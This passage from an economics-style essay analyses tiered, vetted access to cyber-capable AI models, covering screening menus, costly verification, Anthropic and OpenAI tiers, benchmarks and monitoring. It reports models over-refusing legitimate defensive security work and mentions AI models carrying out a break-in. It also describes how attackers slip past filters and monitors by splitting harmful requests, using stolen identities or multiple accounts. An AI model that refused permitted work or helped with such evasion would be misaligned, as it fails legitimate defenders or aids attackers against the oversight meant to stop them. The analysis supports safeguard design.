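If malicious users value access more than legitimate ones, the first bracket is positive, so *q_m* can't be smaller than *q_b*. So as long as both groups feel the burdens equally, no menu can give malicious users less access than legitimate ones. Mussa and Rosen state the same result for their shop, where the seller can't get a keener buyer to take lower quality than a less keen one.

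For example, if full access is worth 10 to a legitimate user and 30 to a malicious one, a fee of 8 leaves the legitimate user with a gain of 2 and the malicious user with a gain of 22. The fee would have to reach 30 to deter the malicious user, but legitimate users leave once it exceeds 10. Paying people to stay away doesn't work either. At a fee of 10, a malicious user gains 20 from access and would want at least that much to give it up, but a legitimate user gains nothing from access and would take the 20 too. A lottery fails for the same reason, since *q* can also represent the probability of getting access.

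Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) also point out in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* that using payments to give a good to whoever values it most is no better for the giver than choosing at random if the value recipients place on the good is independent of the value they would create with it for the giver. If an AI developer's keenest applicants are malicious, this method is worse than choosing at random.

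However, malicious users don't always value access the most. A bank with thousands of systems to protect may value it more than a petty fraudster does, and a criminal who already has a good tool may not pay much for another. If the values in the example were reversed, a fee of 20 would admit all the legitimate users and nobody else. But users also differ within each type. A fee that keeps out the fraudster also keeps out a charity with no security budget. A well-funded group planning a large theft can easily pay it, and is probably among the users the developer would most like to exclude.

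The result also treats access as a single scale, as Mussa and Rosen restrict quality to one dimension. Real capabilities differ in kind, and the two types may want different ones. Suppose full access is still worth 10 to a legitimate user and 30 to a malicious one, but a limited tier that only helps to repair known flaws is worth 8 and 3. A fee of 5 on the limited tier then attracts the legitimate user and not the malicious one, even though the fee burdens both equally. Legitimate users lose the extra 2 they would have got from full access, much as the low-risk customers lose most of their insurance. This works only to the extent that a developer can separate the uses. Finding an unknown flaw is valuable to both types, so a tier that helped with it would appeal to malicious users much more.

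### Burdens that weigh more on malicious users

If the developer can't separate the uses, it can look for burdens that the two types feel differently. Let a user's gain be *v_i q* − *c_i t*, where *c_i* is how heavily type *i* feels each unit of burden. Full access at burden *t* is worthwhile for legitimate users if *v_b* ≥ *c_b t*, and not for malicious ones if *v_m* ≤ *c_m t*. Only legitimate users apply, therefore, if

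*v_m*/*c_m* ≤ *t* ≤ *v_b*/*c_b*,

assuming that a malicious user who is exactly indifferent stays away.

With *v_b* = 10, *c_b* = 1 and *v_m* = 30 as before, any burden between 6 and 10 separates the types if *c_m* = 5. If *c_m* = 2, the burden would have to be at least 15 to deter malicious users and at most 10 to keep legitimate ones, so no burden works. Separation becomes possible at *c_m* = 3. In general, if malicious users value access *k* times as much as legitimate users do, the burden must weigh at least *k* times as heavily on them.

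The developer should choose a burden close to 6, since anything higher burdens legitimate users more without deterring anyone else. Even so, legitimate users lose 6 of the 10 they would gain from free access. Much of this loss benefits nobody, because the developer would collect a fee but gains nothing from the time users spend on paperwork.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Suppose 1,000 people want access and 10 of them are malicious. With a burden of 6, the 990 legitimate users gain 4 each, or 3,960 in total, and the malicious ones stay away. This is better than refusing everybody. With no burden, legitimate users would gain 9,900, but the 10 malicious users would also get access and do harm. Admitting everybody freely is better if each malicious user does less than 594 in harm. When malicious users are rare and not very dangerous, the burden on legitimate users can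 outweigh the harm it prevents. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that a similar trade-off can prevent a stable outcome in insurance. If there are few high-risk customers, a company can attract everyone with a single policy. That makes the separate policies unprofitable, but the single policy isn't stable either.

A developer can combine several burdens, but it should rely mainly on the one with the highest ratio of *c_m* to *c_b*. Suppose logging burdens malicious users five times as much as legitimate ones, and paperwork burdens both equally. If logging alone is enough to deter malicious users, adding paperwork only wastes legitimate users' time. If the developer can impose no more than 4 units of logging on a legitimate user, the same logging takes 20 from a malicious user's gain of 30, and paperwork has to take the other 10. The legitimate user then bears a total burden of 14, which is more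 than access is worth to him.

No direct measurements of these weights seem to exist for AI users, so the following is only reasoning about how the main burdens probably compare:

- Identification costs an honest user a little time and privacy. For a malicious user it also creates a risk of punishment. If he expects a 20% chance that someone traces him and counts the punishment as a loss of 200, identification costs him 40, more than he gains from access. But if he can buy a stolen identity for 5, it costs him only 5, however severe the law is. The price of a convincing stolen identity therefore puts a ceiling on this burden.
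- Logging threatens a malicious user with detection, provided that somebody examines the logs and can recognise misuse. It weighs less on one who splits his work into ordinary-looking requests. It can also weigh heavily on honest users, such as a testing firm whose clients forbid it to share their code.
- Liability deters people with assets within reach of a court. A malicious user abroad with nothing to seize can ignore it, while an honest firm may fear a lawsuit over a mistake. If the firm expects a 1% chance of having to pay 300, liability costs it 3 and the malicious user nothing, so this burden sorts in the wrong direction.
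- Delay may also sort in the wrong direction. A hospital in the middle of an attack needs help today, but a group that plans its thefts months ahead can wait two weeks for approval.
- Money is a heavier burden for anyone who has little of it. Volunteers who maintain free software may find a fee, or the cost of a certificate, much harder to bear than a successful criminal group does.

A burden that separates typical legitimate users from typical malicious ones can still drive away poorly funded defenders. Suppose a volunteer values access at 10, like other legitimate users, but feels each unit of burden twice as heavily. He leaves at any burden above 5, and deterring the typical malicious user takes 6. A burden of 6 would therefore exclude the volunteer but admit a malicious user with a stolen identity, who may have a *c_m* of only 2 and would still gain 18. Waiving some of the burden for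 volunteers would help only if the developer had another way to recognise them, since everyone else would claim to be a volunteer.

Users can also undermine a menu by choosing from it more than once. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that each customer buys only one policy, though they call this assumption objectionable themselves. If customers could hold several, a high-risk one might combine cheap partial policies into generous cover. Similarly, a malicious user with several accounts in a limited tier could get around usage caps, or spread suspicious requests so thinly that no single account stands out. To prevent this, the developer has to recognise when accounts belong to the same person, so even a menu that relies on self-selection needs some identity checks.

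### Evidence that only some users can produce

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty if malicious users can't produce what the better tier requires. The monotonicity result depended on adding together two incentive constraints, one for each type. If only legitimate users can produce a certain certificate, malicious users can't choose the legitimate users' tier, so the constraint for malicious users disappears. The developer can then give certificate holders full access with no burden and everyone else nothing, even if malicious users value access three times as much.

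*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) first formalized this idea. In the standard theory, any type can claim to be any other, but in Green and Laffont's model, the messages someone can send depend on their true type. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies such one-sided imitation to AI agents, which can hide capabilities but not fake them, rather than to the people who use AI.

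With this change, the revelation principle can fail. Economists usually use this principle to simplify the design of menus. It says that anything a menu can achieve is also achievable by asking people what type they are and making it in their interest to answer truthfully. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds if people can tell only some lies. It can fail when a first type can imitate a second and the second can imitate a third, but the first can't imitate the third.

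Suppose the applicants are criminals, freelance testers and testers employed by a firm. Anyone can claim to be a freelancer. A freelancer can also persuade a client to list him as staff, but a criminal has no client who would do this. If the developer wants freelancers to identify themselves truthfully, it can't admit them without also admitting criminals who claim to be freelancers. If it admits only people whom a firm lists as staff, the freelancers get themselves listed and the criminals can't, so the developer admits the right users, although some have given a false job description. *Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) suggests that Green and Laffont's condition for truthful menus may be too restrictive, and goes on to study menus that don't require everyone to be truthful. An easier remedy in this example is to ask for a client who will vouch for the applicant,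 instead of asking about employment, so that freelancers can qualify without lying.

Perfect certificates are rare. If a malicious user can forge or buy one for 12, requiring it takes 12 from his gain and almost nothing from a legitimate user who already has one. Someone who gains 30 would still go ahead, but the developer can now deter him with less additional burden. With *c_m* = 5, offsetting the remaining 18 requires a burden of 3.6 instead of 6, and legitimate users keep 6.4 of their 10. The requirement doesn't deter a malicious user who earned the certificate honestly, which is quite possible when it shows only identity or competence.

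### Whom it pays to check

A developer can also pay to investigate an applicant's claim. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two people who agree to share a risk when only one of them can see how his income turned out, and the other can learn it only through an expensive audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract calls for one only when the first person reports a low income, because he would never gain by overstating his income. Townsend compares this to a bond, where the investor gets a fixed sum and learns the firm's true returns only if it declares bankruptcy. By the same logic, a developer should reserve its investigations for people who claim to qualify for more than the ordinary, restricted model.

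Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule. To see why, suppose the developer checks a share *a* of applicants for full access, always catches a malicious one when it checks, and can impose a penalty *F* on him. He gets *v_m* if nobody checks and loses *F* if somebody does, so he stays away if

(1 − *a*)*v_m* ≤ *aF*, or *a* ≥ *v_m*/(*v_m* + *F*).

With *v_m* = 30 and a penalty of 270, checking one applicant in ten is enough. With a penalty of 30 the developer has to check half of them, and with no penalty beyond refusal, all of them. Random checks therefore save little work when users are beyond the reach of the courts, because those users lose little if they are caught.

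Real checks also make mistakes, so a malicious user who loses nothing by applying has a reason to try even when the check is good. Suppose a check passes 10% of malicious applicants and 95% of legitimate ones. If applying is free, a malicious user expects to gain 10% of 30, or 3, and a legitimate user expects to gain 95% of 10, or 9.5. The developer can separate them with a non-refundable application fee between 3 and 9.5, even though the fee is an equal burden to both. Neither a price nor the check could do this alone. The fee has to be due on application, because if only successful applicants paid it, a malicious user would still have a 10% chance of a large gain. An application fee also discourages repeated attempts, since each one requires another payment.

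If a share *s_b* of legitimate applicants and a share *s_m* of malicious ones pass, the fee *t* must satisfy *s_m v_m* ≤ *t* ≤ *s_b v_b*. Such a fee exists whenever *s_b*/*s_m* is at least *v_m*/*v_b*. The calculation assumes that malicious users all have similar odds of passing and don't know beforehand which of them will pass. A malicious user with genuine documents and a clean record may be almost certain of passing, and he will pay the fee. One who values access at 300 will also pay it, even with a 10% chance of passing.

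Ben-Porath and colleagues studied how to give a single good to one of several candidates who all want it, when there are no payments and the giver can learn any candidate's true value to him at a cost. The best procedure names one favoured candidate, who gets the good unchecked unless another candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. In that case, the giver checks whoever has the highest claim after subtracting checking costs, and hands over the good if the claim is true. Candidates are more likely to be favoured if they are expensive to check, have better prospects or involve less uncertainty. If the giver values keeping the good highly enough, he keeps it by default, and nobody gets it without a check. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to a giver who is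 unsure of the probabilities involved, as an AI developer usually is.

An AI developer can often decide on each applicant separately, because admitting one doesn't reduce the access available to others. Suppose a legitimate user produces a benefit of 100, a malicious one does harm of 1,000,000, and a check costs 20 and never errs. Checking an applicant is better than admitting him unchecked if the chance that he is malicious is above 1 in 50,000, because the expected harm prevented then exceeds 20. Checking is better than refusing him if that chance is below 80%. The developer should therefore check nearly everybody. For a milder tier, where a malicious user does harm of 1,000, it should admit applicants unchecked if their chance of being malicious is below 2%.

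The developer has to be careful about which applicants it exempts from a check, because malicious users may try to qualify for the exemption. Waiving an investigation of Apple is safe enough, since a malicious user can't easily become Apple. But if the developer stopped investigating applicants with a professional website, malicious applicants would make professional websites. The developer therefore needs to estimate how likely an unchecked applicant is to be malicious once people have learned who goes unchecked.

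Checks can also reintroduce selection by willingness to pay. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume at first that being checked is no burden to the candidate. They explain that if it is a burden, the checks open a "back door" for payments, because a candidate who values the good more will accept a greater expected burden for a better chance of getting it. A long security questionnaire may therefore discourage a busy hospital more than a determined criminal, even if every question on it is sensible.

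Deterring malicious users with checks also depends on the developer's commitment to keep checking. If the threat of a check keeps every malicious user away, each check finds only another legitimate applicant, and the developer is tempted to stop checking to save money. If malicious users expect this, they have a reason to return. Townsend's contract avoids the problem by fixing in advance when an audit will happen. A developer could do something similar by committing to a published rate of checks and letting an outside auditor confirm it.

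Some claims, such as a promise to use the model for defence, can be checked only after access is granted. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a prize that goes to one of several candidates based on their claims, with a limited penalty for a winner who turns out to have lied. With many candidates, the best procedure puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds a fraction of those below it, and then draws the winner at random. Including some weaker candidates discourages lying, because a candidate who has a chance of winning honestly gains less by lying. A developer could hardly use this method for its most dangerous capabilities, because it would have to give some self-declared malicious users a chance of access. A later check also won't deter a malicious user if the worst the developer can do is close his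 account and he can get what he wants before that happens.

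## The access tiers in use in 2026

Anthropic has three access tiers, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Both sets of tiers range from defensive work to authorised attacks. Applicants ask for a tier and accept its burdens, much as the customers in the insurance example choose a policy, but the developer also has to approve them.

In the table below, an exploit is code or a procedure that turns a software flaw into a working attack.

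| Tier | Permitted uses | Who can apply | Main burdens | What stays blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity check, multi-factor login, short-lived API keys | Most offensive work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations only | At most 75 users; company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, staff background checks | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
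| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations that can't do this work with Red Team Access | At most 25 users; the same controls plus single sign-on and malware protection; review with the US government | Whatever Anthropic bans in every tier |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, account security, monitoring, legal attestations | Requests that the general model itself refuses, such as many attacks on live systems |
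| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing, with specialised models | Individuals and organisations whose authorised work includes this | The same, plus a list of approved internet addresses for high-risk tools | Data theft, malware deployment, unauthorised testing |

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request in which the user states a malicious intent, but this rule misses users who don't disclose it.

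A higher tier removes automatic blocks, but the rules behind many of those blocks still apply. Once Anthropic stops blocking a user's penetration tests, it relies on that user to attack only systems whose owners have agreed.

The two companies also separate their tiers differently. Anthropic provides the same models in all three tiers and changes the filters, while OpenAI changes the filters for Blue and supplies a different model for Red. Freelance researchers can't get beyond Defense Access at Anthropic, however skilled they are, but OpenAI opens both of its tiers to approved individuals. Anthropic's rule lets it hold an employer responsible and require company devices, but it also excludes harmless freelancers.

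### Project Glasswing

Before October, Anthropic's most permissive form of access was not a listed option that customers could choose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would get the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so the first members paid almost nothing.

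In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Under the admission rule, a company that so many people depend on poses less risk, because it is unlikely to be a criminal front, and the benefit of admitting it, *B*, is unusually large.

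The model found many flaws. Anthropic's staff had already used it to find one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Glasswing partners then found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity.

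Those totals come from only 33 reports, and Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the organisations classified their findings in different ways and that fewer than half said how many flaws they had patched. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches have been released so far. That is about 7% of the flaws found, though the true share is presumably higher because many organisations gave no figure. Finding flaws protects people only once the flaws are fixed, and a long list of unfixed ones would be valuable to a thief.

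An estimate of *B* should also exclude the flaws that ordinary models or human testers would have found anyway. Several partners told Anthropic that the models had saved them months or years of work, which suggests that the models made a large difference. But Anthropic chose these big organisations partly because they had so much software to protect, so a typical applicant to the new programme will probably benefit less.

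In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older verification programme that had given security teams reduced safeguards on less capable models. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the strictest tier, and didn't need fresh approval for the models they already used. The tier therefore began with organisations that had been invited, while newcomers have to show that they are authorised to test things like flight systems or power grids. The old members may be just as trustworthy, but they don't necessarily need offensive tools of this kind. Anthropic itself advises approved organisations to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks.

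Google was one of the launch partners, and it also distributes all three of Anthropic's tiers through its cloud platforms.

### What Daybreak members can use

OpenAI's general models have two layers of protection. Filters outside the model screen requests, and the model's own training leads it to refuse some of those that get through. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters. For defenders this was overdue, since many of them had been getting frequent refusals from all the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models while responding to a break-in. (OpenAI's own models had carried out that break-in.)

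Daybreak Red members also get models that OpenAI has trained for security work and to refuse less. GPT-5.6-Cyber, released with the new tiers in August, beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning known flaws into working exploits on a test called ExploitGym. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploitation test with the standard limit of 300 steps, Sol with Blue access did best. A team that mostly reads code and writes reports might therefore be happy with Blue even if Red cost nothing extra.

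The rules for what Daybreak members may do with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next general model, are less settled. Before the model's release, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity capabilities first and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. At launch, Astra could be used for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not for creating exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* predicted that trusted Daybreak users would eventually be able to use it for more complex work. It isn't clear whether Blue members can do so yet.

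Some Red customers have something close to it. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as an Astra model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that it outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

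OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the top level on its cybersecurity risk scale, and rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High. Daybreak Red therefore covered a considerably more dangerous bundle in November than in August. Under the admission rule, an increase in *H*, the harm that a malicious member could do, calls for better odds that each member is legitimate. OpenAI responded by offering the new model to a limited number of Red customers first, which in effect created an unnamed third tier. A member who passed the checks for the August model hasn't necessarily passed whatever checks OpenAI now applies.

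Some researchers think the limits are already too tight. They complain that Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who download open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If those models are as good as the researchers say, OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm than they seem to. But *B* is also smaller, because defenders can download the same models.

### What the tiers block

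Anthropic tested its tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times, for 50 trials per tier. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as Help Net Security reported.

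The 34 successes in 50 trials are a 68% success rate, practically the same as the model's 67.6% with no safeguards. So on these challenges, Red Team Access gives users the model's full capability. Help Net Security also says that the tier still has real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware. None of the 50 trials triggered a block, so the test presumably involved few such actions. It therefore can't show how well the blocks work or how much more a user gets from Specialized Access.

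If the four successes under Defense Access all came from attempts at the same challenge, the filters mostly miss one kind of operation. If they came from four different challenges, the filters have a small chance of missing many kinds. In that case, someone who could keep trying with an 8% chance each time would have an 81% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, if the attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the blocked ones.

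The results help explain why Anthropic asks for less evidence in the lower tier. If the harm a malicious member does were proportional to the model's success rate on this benchmark, he would do 8.5 times (34/4) as much harm with Red Team Access as with Defense Access. For the same benefit per legitimate user, Anthropic could then accept odds of malice 8.5 times as high in Defense Access. Real harm won't be proportional to a benchmark score, and four successes are too few for a precise ratio, but it seems right that Anthropic can accept higher odds of malice in the lower tier.

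An internal OpenAI test measures how often models respond to requests involving advanced techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access.

On these requests, Blue access makes almost no difference, and users get much more help only at Red. Blue removes the outer filters, but this adds only half a percentage point because the model itself still refuses nearly everything. One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a tool that bypasses the protection on a Mac's stored passwords and decrypts the browser's cookies. A tester could use it to show a client what an intruder could take, and a thief could use it to get into other people's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with this request.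 Sol refused with and without Blue access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused.

The two companies' figures aren't comparable because OpenAI's test counted requests that the model answered rather than refused, while Anthropic's counted operations that worked. OpenAI also wrote its own test, so outsiders can't tell how closely its requests match what security teams ask for.

Neither test measures how often the filters block defensive work that Defense Access is supposed to allow, such as malware analysis. CyScenarioBench consists of attacks, so blocking 46 of 50 is roughly what a tier meant for defence should do. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked while it refines the filters.

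More importantly, both tests measure only what members can do, so Anthropic would have got the same 50, 46 and 0 blocked trials if it had admitted applicants at random. The figures show that the tiers differ in what they block. Whether the right people are in each tier depends on the screening's error rates, which are unpublished.

### Biology, and how the stakes change the design

The same developers restrict biological capabilities separately. OpenAI attaches the vetting to a specialised life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, as with Daybreak Red. Anthropic's cyber tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, so a firm with permission to attack power grids gets the same refusals about pathogens as any other customer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company provides that model to vetted organisations because of its abilities in both fields. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences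 Verification Program, which Liu mentions in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post about applying to the cyber programme. Separate programmes make sense because a certificate in penetration testing doesn't show whether somebody can be trusted with a virus.

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools. Managed access lies between open release and general refusal, as do all the tiers in the table. It is harder to maintain for many biological tools than for Claude or GPT, because scientists often download them and run them on their own computers. After handing over a copy, the developer can't adjust the filters or take the tool back, so it has to rely entirely on screening users beforehand.

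How strict that check should be depends mainly on how much harm a malicious user could do and how many legitimate users there are for each malicious one. The earlier example, with 20,000 applicants, 20 of them malicious, can stand for a mild cybersecurity tier. Its check was more than good enough when *H* was 1,000 times *B*.

Now suppose that a biology tier attracts 500 applicants, one of them malicious, and that *H* is a million times *B* because the worst case is a pandemic (these figures are also invented). The odds start at 1 to 499 and have to fall below 1 to 1,000,000, so the check has to improve them about 2,000-fold. If it passes 95% of legitimate applicants, it can pass at most about 1 in 2,100 malicious ones. Even testing such a check would be hard. The developer would need to submit about 6,300 realistic fake applications, more than twelve times the number of genuine ones, and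 have every one refused to be 95% confident that the check was good enough.

A developer in this position has several ways out:

- It can spend more on each applicant. An investigation costing $10,000 per applicant, with interviews and a visit to the laboratory, would come to $5 million for the biology tier and $200 million for the cybersecurity one.
- It can offer less. If withholding the most dangerous knowledge brings *H* down to 10,000 times *B*, the check may pass about 1 malicious applicant in 21, which seems achievable. This is close to Wybitul's proposal to rate each component of sensitive knowledge separately.
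- It can refuse everyone and make exceptions for people it already knows. Refusing all 500 applicants sacrifices the benefit to 499 legitimate users, compared with 19,980 in cybersecurity, so a small field makes a general refusal much cheaper.

When there are many legitimate users, turning people away therefore does more harm, which is a reason for a broad tier with quick decisions, like Defense Access. But the developer also can't get to know each applicant, so it has to rely on documents and automated checks. In biology, the worst case may be far worse and probably far fewer people need the riskiest knowledge, which are both reasons for slow, individual decisions.

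The two fields also differ in how quickly defenders can use a head start. A software company that finds a flaw first can sometimes release a patch within days, which makes the flaw much less useful to attackers who also find it. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, so Glasswing's approach of giving defenders early access would probably work less well against a pathogen.

Caps on users address a different risk, that someone at a legitimate organisation misuses their access. Suppose that 200 legitimate organisations have Specialized Access and each fills all 25 of its places, so that 5,000 people have access. If each person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. With 75 places each, the chance would be 78%. The expected number of such people is roughly what matters when society can absorb and repair the harm, but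 for a possible pandemic even a 39% chance of misuse would be far too high. Anthropic counts every administrator towards its caps, and an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

### How far these are menus

In an economist's menu, users sort themselves by what they choose. Legitimate users of Anthropic's programme do this to some extent, because the higher tiers are more powerful but admit fewer people. Suppose a hospital group has 200 staff who do security work, and each gains 1 from Defense Access and 1.5 from Red Team Access. The group gains 200 from the lower tier, which has no default limit on users, but only 112.5 from the higher one, where it can have at most 75 users. A testing firm with 40 staff who gain 1 and 5 respectively gets 40 from Defense Access and 200 from Red Team Access. Each prefers the tier intended for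 it, even if Anthropic knows nothing about its work.

The separation is weaker if the hospital group can have both tiers. An organisation approved for more than one tier can assign them to different teams, so the group could put 75 people on Red Team Access, leave the other 125 on Defense Access and gain 237.5. It would then apply for the higher tier unless the extra burdens reduced that gain by at least 37.5. For much the same reason, Rothschild and Stiglitz had to assume that each customer buys only one insurance policy. Anthropic relies on its review and on organisations following its advice to give each team only the access it needs.

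Menus do much less to separate malicious users from legitimate ones here. None of the tiers is meant for malicious users, who are supposed to be left with the ordinary public models. A criminal group and a testing firm want Red Team Access for the same capabilities, so a request for it doesn't show which kind of applicant made it. Applicants also risk little by asking, because those who fail to qualify for a high tier can still get a lower one. To separate users by their choices, a menu would have to make requesting a high tier unattractive to malicious users before anyone reviewed the request.

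According to an October version of Anthropic's help page, applicants filled out a single application and Anthropic placed them at the highest tier their information supported, so they chose only whether to apply and what evidence to show. In the version current in December, applicants apply for a particular tier. The change may make little difference in practice if almost everyone who qualifies for more access wants it.

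These requirements vary in how well they screen applicants. An honest applicant for Red Team Access has to pay, possibly a lot, for background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic, while a dishonest one can falsely attest to having them. In the terms used earlier, *c_m* is then lower than *c_b*, the reverse of what screening requires. Controls enforced by software work better because dishonest applicants must also comply. In Anthropic's developer console, for example, a workspace stays inactive until its login and key settings meet the tier's requirements. But changing a setting is unlikely to burden a dishonest applicant more than an honest one.

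Price plays almost no part in deciding who gets access. Anthropic's programme requires a paid plan, but Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words), about a third of the price the company had announced for Mythos Preview. Both companies also pay for some defenders' access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, who are among the users a high fee would drive away. Subsidies give impostors another reason to apply, but probably a minor one for somebody who wants the blocked capabilities.

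The closest thing to a true self-selecting option is Claude Security, which customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use without applying to the verification programme. Claude Mythos 5 scans their code and gives them a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can direct a model themselves, and much lower when they receive only specific outputs such as a patch. Claude Security is like the limited tier in the earlier example, which was worth 8 to a legitimate user and 3 to a malicious one.

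How well the product sorts users depends on how little its output helps an attacker. It is meant for code the customer owns, but a thief could again present a bank's stolen code as his own and receive a list of the bank's weak points. He would still have to write the exploits himself or with another model, which is an obstacle for an amateur but much less of one for a skilled group.

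## Learning about users from what they do

After admitting a user, a developer can compare what he does with what he said he would do. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September letter to a successful applicant, lifted the default blocks on penetration testing and similar work, but only for the uses described in the application. Anthropic would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke the access if the activity fell outside those uses. A description of planned work is weak evidence when somebody applies, but it becomes more useful once the developer can check it against the user's activity. If a user asked for help with malware analysis and is now working on a hospital's login page, the developer has reason to ask him why.

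However, a malicious user who hopes for better access later has a reason to behave well now.

### What developers record

Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this rule applied to all versions of Mythos and Fable in November 2026. Fable is a generally available model with the same core as Mythos and more safeguards. Anthropic also requires retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, including members who use only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

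A filter that checks one request at a time doesn't need stored data, but it can't detect patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and data extortion campaigns also tend to be detectable only across many requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a user can spread the ordinary-looking requests of a decomposition attack over several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk for entire operations and campaigns.

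Long projects give the developer many chances to notice signs of misuse. In biology, OpenAI expects that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps. If an attacker needs 60 harmful answers and each request has an independent 3% chance of raising a flag, the chance of at least one flag is 84%. (The 60 and the 3% are invented, as are the figures in the examples below.) But a classifier that misses the first request because it looks ordinary will probably miss similar ones, so the real chance could be much lower.

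The same arithmetic also affects legitimate users. A classifier that wrongly flags one request in 10,000 will flag about 5% of legitimate users who send 500 requests each. Security professionals are heavy users, and their ordinary work looks more like an attack than most people's does.

Automated systems review the stored data first. By default no Anthropic employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, the automated systems have flagged it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do this. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after the retention period unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Once the data is deleted, Anthropic may still know that it flagged nothing on an account, but it can't check the old requests with a better classifier.

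### From a flag to a decision

Most flagged users are probably innocent, because so few users are malicious. In the earlier example, a check let in 18,981 legitimate applicants and 2 malicious ones. Suppose monitoring then flags the 2 malicious users and 5% of the legitimate ones. The developer has 951 flagged users, of whom 949 have done nothing wrong.

If the harm from a malicious user is 10,000 times the benefit from a legitimate one, the developer should remove all 951 under the admission rule, since odds of about 1 to 475 that a flagged user is malicious are far too high. That would be harsh on the 949 legitimate users, but it is avoidable if somebody reviews each case first, perhaps by asking for the contract behind a suspicious penetration test. If the harm were only 100 times the benefit, the developer could leave all the flagged users alone, even without a review.

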